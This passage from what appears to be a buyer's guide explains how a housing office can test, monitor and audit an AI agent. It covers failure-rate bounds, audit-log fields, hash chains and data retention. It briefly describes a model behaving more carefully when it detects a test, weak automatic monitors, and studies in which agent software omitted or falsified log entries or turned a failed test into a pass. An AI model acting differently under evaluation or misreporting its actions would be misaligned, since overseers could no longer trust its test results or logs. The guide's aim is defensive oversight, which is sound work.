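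**Tool use.** An agent has to cope when databases time out or return errors. In the same study, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20% and, separately, changed the format of the data the tools returned. Most models handled both well, and better than they handled rewording. The office should also check what the agent tells the resident after a failed tool call.

**Resistance to prompt injection.** An average over typical requests is a poor measure of this, because an attacker looks for the one message that works and can keep trying. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study. A useful record gives the number of attempts, the attackers' skill, what they knew about the agent's instructions, whether they could adapt after each failure, and which tools they managed to misuse. Every model in the public prompt-injection competition failed at least once, so a vendor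 that reports no successful attacks may not have tried very hard. AIUC-1 certification comes with its own test programme.

The limits that the tenancy database enforces need a separate check. A tester can bypass the agent and send the database a request to change another resident's record. The database should reject this request every time.

### How many runs are enough

An agent that gets through 300 test conversations without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero, because the test may have missed failures by luck. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1%. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At 2,000 conversations a day, that could still mean up to 20 failures a day.

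There is a shortcut for this calculation: after *n* clean runs, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*. To get the bound down to 0.1%, or two failures a day, the office needs about 3,000 clean runs. Every failure raises the bound:

| Failures found | Upper bound after 300 runs | Per day | Upper bound after 3,000 runs | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20 | 0.10% | 2 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 31 | 0.16% | 3 |
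| 2 | 2.1% | 42 | 0.21% | 4 |

The office's sample record, with two failures in 300, would thus be compatible with 42 failures a day at worst. The best single estimate is two in 300, or about 13 a day.

Running 3,000 conversations takes little staff time if a program plays the residents and checks the database. Having staff read every conversation, at five minutes each, takes 250 hours. This is a good reason to automate scoring wherever the right answer is a database entry, and to save staff time for questions of policy.

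The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and in practice they often aren't. If the office writes 200 requests and runs each one ten times, it has 2,000 runs, but repeats of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If each request either always works or always fails, the repeats add nothing, and 2,000 runs without a failure support the same upper bound on the failure rate as 200, about 1.5%. If the repeats were fully independent, the bound would be 0.15%. The right figure lies somewhere in between, and a test without failures can't show where. The cautious choice is to count different requests instead of runs.

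It also assumes that the test requests are like the real ones. Suppose 100 real conversations a day, or one in 20, are about changing contact details. A random sample of 300 requests contains about 15 of these. If the agent handles all 15 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for contact changes is still 18%, so it could be mishandling 18 of them a day even though it passed the whole test. The office would need to test about 300 contact changes without a failure to bring that bound down to 1%.

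The bound also doesn't hold if the scoring misses failures, or if the vendor fixes each failure and reruns the same 300 requests until all of them pass. In the second case, the vendor has adjusted the agent to those requests, so only new ones can show how the agent performs on other requests.

### Succeeding every time

An agent with a high average success rate can still fail some residents. Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure for customer service called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all *k* independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Eight residents could easily ask to change a phone number in one morning. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is only 43% (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43).

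To estimate it, a tester runs each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With ten runs per task and *k* = 8, there are 45 such groups. A task that succeeds ten times out of ten scores 1, one that succeeds nine times scores 9/45 or 0.2, and one that succeeds eight times scores 1/45. Anything lower scores 0.

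Vendors sometimes quote a measure with a similar name, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This is useful for a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but not for judging an agent that updates contact details, because a wrong attempt has already changed the database.

Pass^k also distinguishes between agents with the same average score. Suppose one agent handles each of ten kinds of request correctly 90% of the time, while another always handles nine kinds correctly and always fails at the tenth. Both score 90% on single attempts, but on pass^8 the first scores 43% and the second 90%. A buyer should much prefer the second, because staff can handle the tenth kind of request.

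In the original 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try and scored about 25% on pass^8, which requires success on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have given a pass^8 of only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been quite dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

Models have improved a great deal since, but the gap remains. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on the customer service tasks over 24 months of model releases, and hardly any on the general assistant tasks. Whether a model succeeded on a given task still often varied from run to run. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses harder tasks, in which an agent working for a bank has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 linked documents. In March 2026 the best models succeeded about 25.5% of the time on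 a single try, and much less often over repeated tries. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best models reached only about 40% even when researchers put the necessary documents directly into the instructions, so finding the right document was only part of the difficulty. Newer models may well score higher. A city's rules on rent, repairs and waiting lists are also spread over many documents, so the office should test its agent on questions that need more than one.

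Other kinds of work show the same pattern. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-step tool use in software products, the best model, Kimi-K3, completed 88% of tasks at least once in three tries but only 59% all three times. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test for data analysts correctly on all five attempts.

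Even on very easy questions, models score lower when they have to be right every time than on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a photo that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but only 85.8% on average when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. Much of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time on each try would be right four times in a row about 89% of the time. The test is harsher than everyday use because it was built only from starting questions that at least one model had got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the errors were in visual perception, which matters little for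 an agent that reads text.

The choice of measure can determine the result when a buyer compares bids. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites a test of tool use in which agents' scores were within 7 points of each other for succeeding at least once in five tries, but 44 points apart for succeeding all five times. A buyer who saw only the first set of scores would think the agents were nearly the same.

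### How a pooled score misleads

An overall score can also hide large differences between types of task. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests software that checks agents' permissions before the agents start work. It contains 1,187 agent configurations collected from six sources, and the software has to flag any tool or permission that the agent doesn't need for its task.

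The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. If *P* is the share of flagged permissions that really are unnecessary, and *R* is the share of unnecessary permissions that the software flags, then F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). A checker that combines five simple rules scored 0.654 overall. To judge whether that is good, the researchers compared it with a rule that flags every permission without looking. This rule never misses anything, so its score depends only on how common unnecessary permissions are. The breakdown, which Zhao published separately, looks like this:

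| Source of the configurations | Five-rule checker | Flag everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (teams of agents) | 0.448 | 0.388 | +0.060 |
| n8n (workflow templates) | 0.411 | 0.154 | +0.257 |
| MCP (tool connectors) | 0.644 | 0.654 | −0.010 |
| InjecAgent (prompt-injection tests) | 0.961 | 0.750 | +0.211 |
| SWE-agent (coding tasks) | 0.570 | 0.574 | −0.004 |
| Synthetic (made for the test) | 0.842 | 0.763 | +0.079 |
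| **All** | **0.654** | **0.601** | **+0.053** |

The checker's lowest score is 0.411, on the n8n templates, but that is where it improves most on flagging everything. On two other sources it does slightly worse than flagging everything. Its highest score, 0.961 on the InjecAgent configurations, is suspect because the tool that the agent needs always comes first in the list. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags all the others, without reading their names, scores a perfect 1.000. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a score on this source measures how the data was put together. Zhao, who also led the CatchBench work, points out that none of the six scores shows how the checker would do on a new agent.

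The housing office can run into the same problem. A vendor might test an agent on 900 questions about opening hours and 100 requests to change contact details. If the agent gets 99% of the questions right but only 60% of the changes, it scores 95% overall. The vendor could honestly report that score without the office learning that 40 changes failed.

An agent that refuses every contact change would pass every test of whether strangers can alter a resident's record, but it would also stop residents from updating their own details. Each forbidden request in the test set should therefore be paired with a legitimate one, such as the same change requested by the resident herself, and the testing record should give both scores.

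Bidders' agents should be tested on the same tasks and scored by the same judge. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of easy and hard ones, and the judge, so scores from two vendors' separate tests are hardly comparable.

### Which changes void a test

All these numbers belong to one configuration. TAIRC, which counts even a new subcontractor as a possible reason to retest, advises agencies to define in advance which changes matter and what each one triggers. The housing office could put a schedule like this in the contract:

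| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or safety filter | All four |
| Reworded instructions | Ordinary tasks, policy compliance and prompt injection |
| New tool or wider permission | Policy compliance, tool use and prompt injection |
| Edited web pages or documents | Questions that depend on them |
| No known change for three months | A fixed sample from all four |

The last row covers unannounced changes. For changes in the other rows, the vendor must give notice and keep the old version running until the new results arrive.

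A retest needs more runs than many buyers expect. Suppose an update triples the failure rate from 1% to 3%. With 300 runs before and 300 after, the office would see around three failures and then nine. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven if the update had changed nothing, so the office couldn't be sure that the update was at fault. It should also read the new failures. If all nine involve the same tool, the cause is fairly clear.

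Many faults can be detected without statistics because they occur when something the agent depends on stops working. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that staff had built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. Nobody could answer when asked how they would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, or who would get the alert.

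The proposed "readiness contract" is a list of minimum conditions that must hold before anyone treats the agent as ready for use. For an agent that extracts information from documents, the conditions might be that it can reach its sources, that sample queries return current material, that its tools work and return the expected fields, that its output has the required structure, and that a named person is responsible for it. A program checks the list on a schedule and after every change to the model, the sources, the permissions or the tools. If a condition fails, the agent is not fully ready, though some of its answers may still be right.

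Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor by customising ChatGPT and tested it on six scenarios. It rated the agent not ready in four, where a source document was missing, a required field was absent from the output, a tool had returned an error, or the agent had no owner. In the fifth, the auditor could not verify whether a source was up to date, so it reported readiness as unknown. In the sixth, it had no access to the agent's private settings, so it made no claim about them and listed the evidence it would need. All six results matched what the researchers expected.

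This evidence is thin because the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, and they didn't measure how many faults the auditor misses or how often it raises false alarms. The auditor also runs on a language model, so an update could change its behaviour, just as it could change the agent's. Still, buyers could use "unknown" as the auditor does. If a vendor will not reveal which model version its agent uses, the office should list the version as "unknown" in the test record and not assume that the old results still apply.

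### What pilots and live monitoring add

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Simulated residents tend to write in the same tidy style, and a test database may hold only a few dozen invented tenants. If the model picks up on such signs, it may follow the rules more carefully than it would with real residents, and the test record will make the service look better than it is. Testers can make a test harder to detect by replaying old conversations with changed names and filling the database with realistic entries, but they can't prove that the model failed to detect it.

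A pilot with real residents removes most of these signs. A hundred conversations a day for 30 days makes 3,000, which is enough in principle for an upper bound of 0.1%. But a pilot has no answer key, so someone has to work out what the agent should have done in each conversation. If staff check only one conversation in ten, the bound rises to 1%. The first month may also attract few attackers and miss the requests that arrive when rents go up or the heating season starts. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full service.

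Live monitoring covers the months after that, but automatic monitors still miss a lot. Zhao and colleagues tested methods for predicting whether a run will fail from the pattern of the agent's steps. They scored each method by how often it rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On 660 customer service runs from τ-bench, the best method averaged 0.645 while the runs were still in progress, and the best score with the complete record was 0.665. When the language models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 read the records of 126 other failed runs, they picked out the decisive mistake only 45% to 50% of the time, even though they were told that each run had failed.

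A monitor is also limited to what the logs contain, and it often finds a wrong address only after the database has accepted it.

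## Audit logs and what they can prove

Suppose a resident complains that she missed a repair because the office rang the wrong number. The tenancy database holds a number she says she never gave. Staff need to know whether the AI agent entered it, at whose request, and what the agent said. The only detailed account is the agent's audit log, which the vendor's software writes. Staff can use the log to settle the complaint only if its entries are detailed enough and somebody other than the vendor can check them.

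### What an entry should contain

A useful entry for a changed phone number has eight fields:

| Field | Sample entry | What staff learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | Release 4.2 | Which configuration record applies |
| Person served | Tenant 20817 | Who was talking to the agent |
| Tool | Change contact details | What kind of action the agent requested |
| Exact arguments | Tenancy 20817; mobile phone; 555 0142 | Whose record would change, and to what |
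| Authority | Login session 7731, issued by the city's login service | Why the agent was allowed to do it |
| Time | 16 November 2026, 09:14:05 UTC | Where the action falls in the order of events |
| Result | Database accepted the change | Whether the change took effect |
| Linking identifier | C-48816 | Which entry in the database's own log belongs to it |

The tenant number appears twice because the two can differ in an attack. If tenant 20817 is talking to the agent while the arguments name tenancy 20934, the entry shows that the agent tried to change somebody else's record.

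An entry that said only "contact details changed" would not show whether the agent entered the number the resident typed. Staff also need to be able to recover the old number, because the database overwrites it. The linking identifier is a code that the agent's software creates for each action and sends with the request, so that the database can store it too. Without this code, staff have to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several residents update their details in the same minute.

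*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if the office allows only logged-in residents to change contact details but the log leaves out the login session, the log can't show whether the agent followed that rule.

The log also needs to record failed actions. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email can't tell an ordinary retry from an attempt to get around the policy. At the housing office, a neighbour might try three wrong dates of birth before guessing the right one, and a log of only successful changes would make this look like a normal request.

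### What the AI Act and the draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the logs are meant to help detect risks and major changes, and to let the vendor monitor the product after the sale and the buyer monitor its operation. The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Even if the housing agent were high-risk, Article 12 would not explicitly require the vendor to log the new phone number.

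The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires vendors (Article 19) and buyers (Article 26) of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for as long as the system's purpose requires, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for the housing office. If the agent enters a wrong address in November and the office first uses that address in June, to send a letter about a rent increase, the log entry may already be gone.

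ISO/IEC 24970, the planned international standard on AI system logging, goes into more detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft released for comment in November 2025, lists possible components of a log entry, including a time, a source, a type of event and the data itself. VDE's summary adds that logs must capture errors and how the system dealt with them, including retries and escalation. The vendor's technical documentation must also explain why the system logs some events and not others, and what happens if log storage fills up. The office should ask for that explanation, because if an agent keeps changing phone numbers while its log is full, those changes go unrecorded.

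Its European counterpart is prEN 18229-1, CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, vendors who follow it are legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. The draft links log retention to harm. If a possible harm is irreversible, the vendor must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and its cause, which is a better rule for contact details than a fixed six months.

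The same draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the vendor to verify that the system ran in the version sold and within its intended purpose. The definition doesn't include buyers, so the office needs a contract clause that gives it access to the logs. The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". Vendors who advertise log integrity often mean only that nobody has altered the entries, which is a much weaker property.

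The third document is a draft on AI identity management from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It describes how an agent proves who it is and what it may do. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by one of the drafters, explains that the draft began as a personal proposal to combine existing login and permission standards instead of inventing new ones. An IETF working group published its own version in September 2026. Zhao notes that the draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These include the action requested but not the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A vendor could follow the draft exactly and still not log which phone number its agent entered. The software security non-profit OWASP does recommend logging such values.

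| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | What it requires | What the office should add in its contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law; applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic recording of events | The eight fields |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, in the approval stage since 28 August | Error details and handling, times, components, and user IDs where privacy permits | Authority and exact arguments for every tool call |
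| prEN 18229-1 | Draft under approval; publication planned for May 2027 | Enough to verify version and purpose; retention tied to harm | The buyer's own access to the logs |
| IETF draft on AI identity management | Work in progress; no legal force | Seven minimum fields and tamper-evident records | Exact arguments |

Three further proposals to the IETF would fill some of these gaps. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) describes a common signed format for an agent's messages and tool calls, which would let a buyer read logs from different vendors with the same software. A draft on authorisation evidence links each request that somebody authorised to the request that the software then sent. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) covers how audit information can travel with a request from one system to another. All three are individual submissions, and vendors have no duty to follow them.

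### How hash chains and signatures work

Logs that vendors call "tamper-proof" usually rely on a hash chain, which makes changes visible but can't prevent them, so "tamper-evident" is more accurate.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. A hash chain applies the function to a log in four steps:

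1. The software computes the hash of the first entry.
2. It joins that hash to the second entry and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It continues in this way, so that each hash depends on the current entry and on every entry before it.
4. An auditor later repeats the calculation from the first entry and compares the results.

A toy version with small numbers makes the effect easier to see. Let each entry be a number. To get the next hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry and keep the last two digits, starting from 0. (This rule would be easy to cheat, unlike a real hash function.)

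| Log | Entries | Hashes |
|---|---|---|
| As first written | 42, 15, 63 | 42, 09, **26** |
| Second entry changed afterwards | 42, 16, 63 | 42, 10, **33** |
| Second entry never written | 42, 63 | 42, **57** |

An auditor who noted the final hash of the first log, 26, will notice the change in the second row because recalculating the hash gives 33. In the third row, the software never recorded the second action, so the auditor notes 57, later calculates 57 again, and finds nothing wrong.

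The auditor's note is essential because a vendor that changes an old entry can recompute all the later hashes and present a new chain that is just as consistent as the old one. To rule this out, somebody else has to hold a checkpoint, a copy of a recent hash that the vendor can't change. The housing office could have the latest hash sent to its own server every night. The vendor could then rewrite only the entries made since the last copy was sent without the office noticing.

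A digital signature adds proof of origin. The software signs an entry or a hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. This protects the log against a hacker who gets into the storage but doesn't have the key. The vendor does have the key, so it can still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

Nian and colleagues grade log integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed. They report on Aegis, a program some of them built that checks every tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained entry about it. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. No resident would notice that delay, so a vendor can hardly cite speed as a reason not to sign its log.

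### Why an unaltered log can still be wrong

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain detects false log entries written by the agent's own software. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain flagged none of the 28 faults, because the software had computed the hashes from the already falsified log. A second log, kept outside the software, flagged all 28.

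This outside log collects its entries at two points that the agent can't avoid. A relay between the agent's software and the model copies every request and reply, and a monitor on the computer where the agent works records every program the agent starts and every file it changes. Another program compares the outside log with the agent's own log. If an entry appears only in the outside log, the agent's software omitted it, and if it appears only in the agent's log, it was invented or altered.

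The 28 runs were the easiest test, since the researchers had planted the faults and knew where to look. For the next test, they fixed their comparison rules in advance and ran three coding agents 84 times on a model from another vendor. They then altered copies of these logs, and the comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations, with no false alarms on the originals. On an earlier set of logs in five formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations. The rules have to exempt text that the agents' software adds to a log, such as error notices. With the exemptions chosen beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs, but after the researchers extended the list, it flagged only one. A housing office that compares two logs for the first time should likewise expect to spend time at first sorting harmless differences from real ones.

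The outside log also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent's log looked complete but, for this or a similar reason, lacked tool calls that the model had made.

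Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Dai and colleagues gave 115 altered logs and the 115 originals to three language models, one log at a time. Two of the models detected 49% of the alterations. The third detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals as altered. Human readers, deciding by majority vote among three people per log, detected 37%. Yet in 74% to 91% of runs, the same models correctly identified the software fault the agent had been working on. A vendor's incident report can therefore be well written, and even reach the right conclusion, when the log it is based on is missing entries.

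The researchers also built a case in which the software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the log, so the copy of the model's traffic contained the same false result. The monitor on the computer still had the code that a program returns when it fails, and this exposed the failure in all 11 runs that had one. The equivalent at the housing office would be software that reports "updated" to the model after the tenancy database has rejected a change. Only the database's own log would then show that nothing had changed.

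Whoever runs the outside log could also falsify it. Dai and colleagues therefore checked their log against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched exactly. A buyer can ask whether the model provider keeps such copies, although a contract that protects residents' privacy may require the provider to delete them.

These tests all used coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to an agent that talks to tenants. But a hash chain would fail there too, because it cannot contain the hash of an entry that the software never wrote.

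### How to check a claim against the records

Vendors make claims about their agents that sound easy to check, such as "every action is logged". Zhao proposes a method for deciding whether the records bear such a claim out. It borrows from accountants, who ask before accepting an assurance job whether they have suitable criteria and can obtain the evidence. A claim is auditable only if four things are settled before anyone looks at the records:

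- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, with its version;
- the scope, meaning which actions in which period;
- the records needed, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can get them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that an agent's actions complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records cover every action in scope and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

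Zhao gives the example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but nobody can check this because it names no policy, period or records. The auditable version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, version 3 of the firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attached file, approved by a signed-in person before the email is sent. One permission may cover several documents for the same recipient.

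Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, a permission server logs every approval, and the mail gateway logs every email that leaves the firm. What an auditor can conclude depends on what these logs contain:

| State of the evidence | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. Settings only | The agent may email any address, and its settings include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show which emails went out |
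| B. Three logs agree | A user approved a permission at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 to the same recipient with the same file | This email complied; the claim about March is still open |
| C. Confirmation without permission | The agent's chat window logged a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the permission server has no matching approval | Contradicted |
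| D. Lost log | The agent's entry names no permission and has no linking identifier, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E. Extra email | The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state C, the "confirm" click that the firm might cite does not satisfy the policy, because the agent's own interface recorded it and the policy requires an approval on the permission server. If the server's log is complete, one email without that approval is enough to contradict the claim about the whole month. No log can show whether a person who approves an email has read it properly.

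State D is the easiest for an auditor to get wrong. The approval is missing from every surviving record, but it may have been in the log that the firm lost, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log as a fault in its own right. In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that it doesn't log, its software may have dropped the log entry, or a person may have used the same email account. The firm could have ruled out the last possibility by giving the agent its own email account.

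The example also shows why an agent's own log can never support a claim that every action complied. In one version of March, the agent sends 40 emails, each approved by a person. In a second version, it also sends a 41st that nobody approved and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, and so are its hashes and signatures. An auditor who reads only this log has to give the same verdict both times. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The mail gateway's log distinguishes the two cases because it records 40 deliveries in the first and 41 in the second.

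Zhao proves this formally, assuming that the independent record is accurate, that the agent's team cannot change it, and that the agent may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. Dai and colleagues showed that software can be made to invent entries too, so an auditor should check each log for entries missing from the other, as Zhao also recommends. For a verdict of "supported", the auditor also needs to know that no email can bypass the gateway.

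Zhao invented the example for teaching and didn't run an agent. Nobody has tested the method, so it's unknown how long a check takes or how often auditors would reach the right verdict. The proof that support requires an independent record doesn't depend on such a test.

The housing office could apply the method to a vendor's claim that "the agent only changes the details of the resident it is talking to":

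| Element | The office's version |
|---|---|
| Policy | Contact rule, version 2: the record changed must belong to the logged-in resident |
| Scope | All changes made through the agent's database account in November |
| Records and writers | Agent log (vendor), login log (the city's login service), change log (tenancy database) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted by one change that belongs to another tenant's login or, if the login log is complete, to none; supported if the change log is complete and every change has a matching login; otherwise undecidable |

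The method suits rules that a program can check. Checking a claim such as "the agent never gives misleading advice about the waiting list" requires human judgement about each answer, so complete logs are not enough on their own.

### What agent software offers today

Buyers shouldn't expect an independent record to come with the product. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 frameworks, the software kits developers use to build and run agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log written by their own software, and the other 13 kept no such log. A language model read the code and had to cite the relevant lines. A second model, from another company, also found no framework that kept an independently checkable record.

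*Auditable Agents* reports an automated security scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands. The scan found 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it, as if the tenancy database took any tenancy number the agent sent. Nian and colleagues argue that software with such basic gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs, because an auditor can't rely on an entry if an attacker could have steered the action behind it.

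That is plausible, but the scan did not measure it. The tool looks for security flaws and doesn't test whether anyone could reconstruct an action from the logs. Some of the authors also built the tool, and only 134 of the 617 findings were in its highest confidence class. All six projects are open-source, and several are research software. Commercial vendors may do better or worse, and their code is usually closed to buyers. The two studies mainly give buyers a reason to ask for the records themselves instead of a description of the logging features.

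### Three requests a buyer can make

The office should first ask for a sample of real records. A vendor can't hand over other customers' conversations, so before signing, the best source is a pilot or a test account. Staff can spend an afternoon posing as residents. They change a test tenant's number, book an appointment, ask for another tenant's address, and try to book while the calendar is switched off. They then ask the vendor for the log entries of these conversations. Since staff know what happened, they can check whether all eight fields are there, whether the refused and failed requests have entries, and whether the version matches the configuration record. They should also note how long the vendor takes to answer, because a vendor that needs three weeks in a pilot probably won't be faster during a dispute.

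The second request is for **a reconciliation with an independent record**. The office runs the tenancy database, which can log every change on its own. Each night, a program matches the database's entries with the agent's by their linking identifiers and lists the differences:

| Difference | Possible causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the database, no entry in the agent's log | The software dropped the entry, or somebody else used the agent's account | Which system connected to the database |
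| Entry in the agent's log, no change in the database | The call failed, or the software invented the result | What the agent told the resident |
| Both exist, but the values differ | A fault between the agent and the database, or a later edit to one of the logs | The last checkpoint of the agent's log |

The agent needs its own database account for this, so that its changes don't get mixed up with those made by staff. The program should compare every change, because a sample could easily miss a rare fault, and 100 contact changes a day is a small job for a computer. The staff calendar can serve as the independent record for bookings in the same way.

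Answers to questions are harder to reconcile with other records because they leave no trace in a database. If residents reach the agent through the city's own website, the site can store each message as displayed, within the limits of privacy law. The office could then use that copy as evidence of what the agent said, as Moffatt used a screenshot in his claim against Air Canada.

The third request is to **restore evidence from before the last update**. An old log entry may refer to a document, a set of instructions and a model version that no longer exist. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, use the term "evidence recoverability" for a reviewer's ability to reconstruct what an answer was based on after the model, the documents or the policy has changed. Even an answer that cites the right passage of a web page can lose its evidence if somebody overwrites the page.

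Rerunning an old question can't replace the original evidence, because the same question can get a different answer. A list of the documents the agent looked up isn't enough either. In 118 of 221 selected cases from one of Ozturk and Aydiner's tests, the software had cut the passage with the answer before the text reached the model. Nobody could have detected this from a log of document titles. The vendor therefore needs to keep the text the model received, or enough to rebuild it exactly.

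Ozturk and Aydiner propose a restoration test but haven't run it, so there is no evidence yet on how many products would pass. They also belong to the organisation that develops the system they describe. The housing office can run a simple version of the test itself. It picks five conversations from before the last update and asks the vendor for the complete log entries, the configuration record in force on the day of each conversation, and the version of each web page or document the agent used. Staff then compare these with copies the office saved at the time. It is best to try this first shortly after the pilot's first update, while the vendor can still change what it archives.

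## Data handling from the first message to deletion

To pass a restoration test, a vendor must have kept the text its model received, including whatever residents told the agent. A thief can steal any stored copy of that text, and a court can demand one. A buyer needs to know where the copies are before it can judge a vendor's promises about data.

### The path of one message

Suppose a resident writes to the housing office's agent: "I've left my husband. My new number is 555 0142, please don't give it to him." The office needs only the number, but every system that receives the number also receives the rest of the message.

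The vendor's software saves the message in the chat history, then sends it to the model provider. Models generally keep no memory between calls, so the software usually resends the whole conversation with each call. If the agent calls the model six times after this message, the provider receives the sentence about the husband six times. The provider also receives information the resident never typed, because the software adds the database's answer to the conversation when the agent looks up her tenancy. If the lookup tool returns the whole tenancy file, the provider receives her rent arrears and her children's names. Returning only her current phone number avoids this.

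Many providers temporarily keep copies of conversations to look for misuse, and their staff may read those a filter flags. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept messages for up to 30 days when business customers built on its models, and it offered some of these customers "zero data retention", under which it stored nothing after replying.

The tenancy database then stores the new number, as does any text-message service that sends the confirmation. The vendor writes an audit log and often a separate debugging log that its developers use to trace faults. The debugging log is easy to overlook and may contain the full conversation. Support staff may open the conversation if the office reports a problem, and quality reviewers may read it as part of a sample. Backups copy most of this every night.

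The office could agree terms like these with its vendor. The periods are examples and not an industry norm.

| Stop | What it holds | How long | Who can read it | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's chat history | The whole conversation | 90 days | Office staff; vendor support on request | Retention settings and an export on day 91 |
| Model provider | Text sent to the model, and its replies | 0 to 30 days | Misuse reviewers | The provider's contract with the vendor, and the account's retention setting |
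| Tenancy database | Old and new number | The tenancy, plus any legal period | Housing staff | The office's own retention schedule |
| Text-message service | The number and the confirmation | 30 days | That company's support staff | The subcontractor list and that company's terms |
| Audit log | A record of each action | Two years | Office auditors; vendor security staff | Sample entries and a list of people with access |
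| Debugging log | Possibly the full text | 14 days | Vendor's developers | Entries from a test conversation |
| Quality review | Sampled conversations | 30 days | Named reviewers | A log of who opened what |
| Vendor's backups | Copies of the vendor's own stores | 35 days after the original | A few administrators | The backup schedule and the report of a trial restore |

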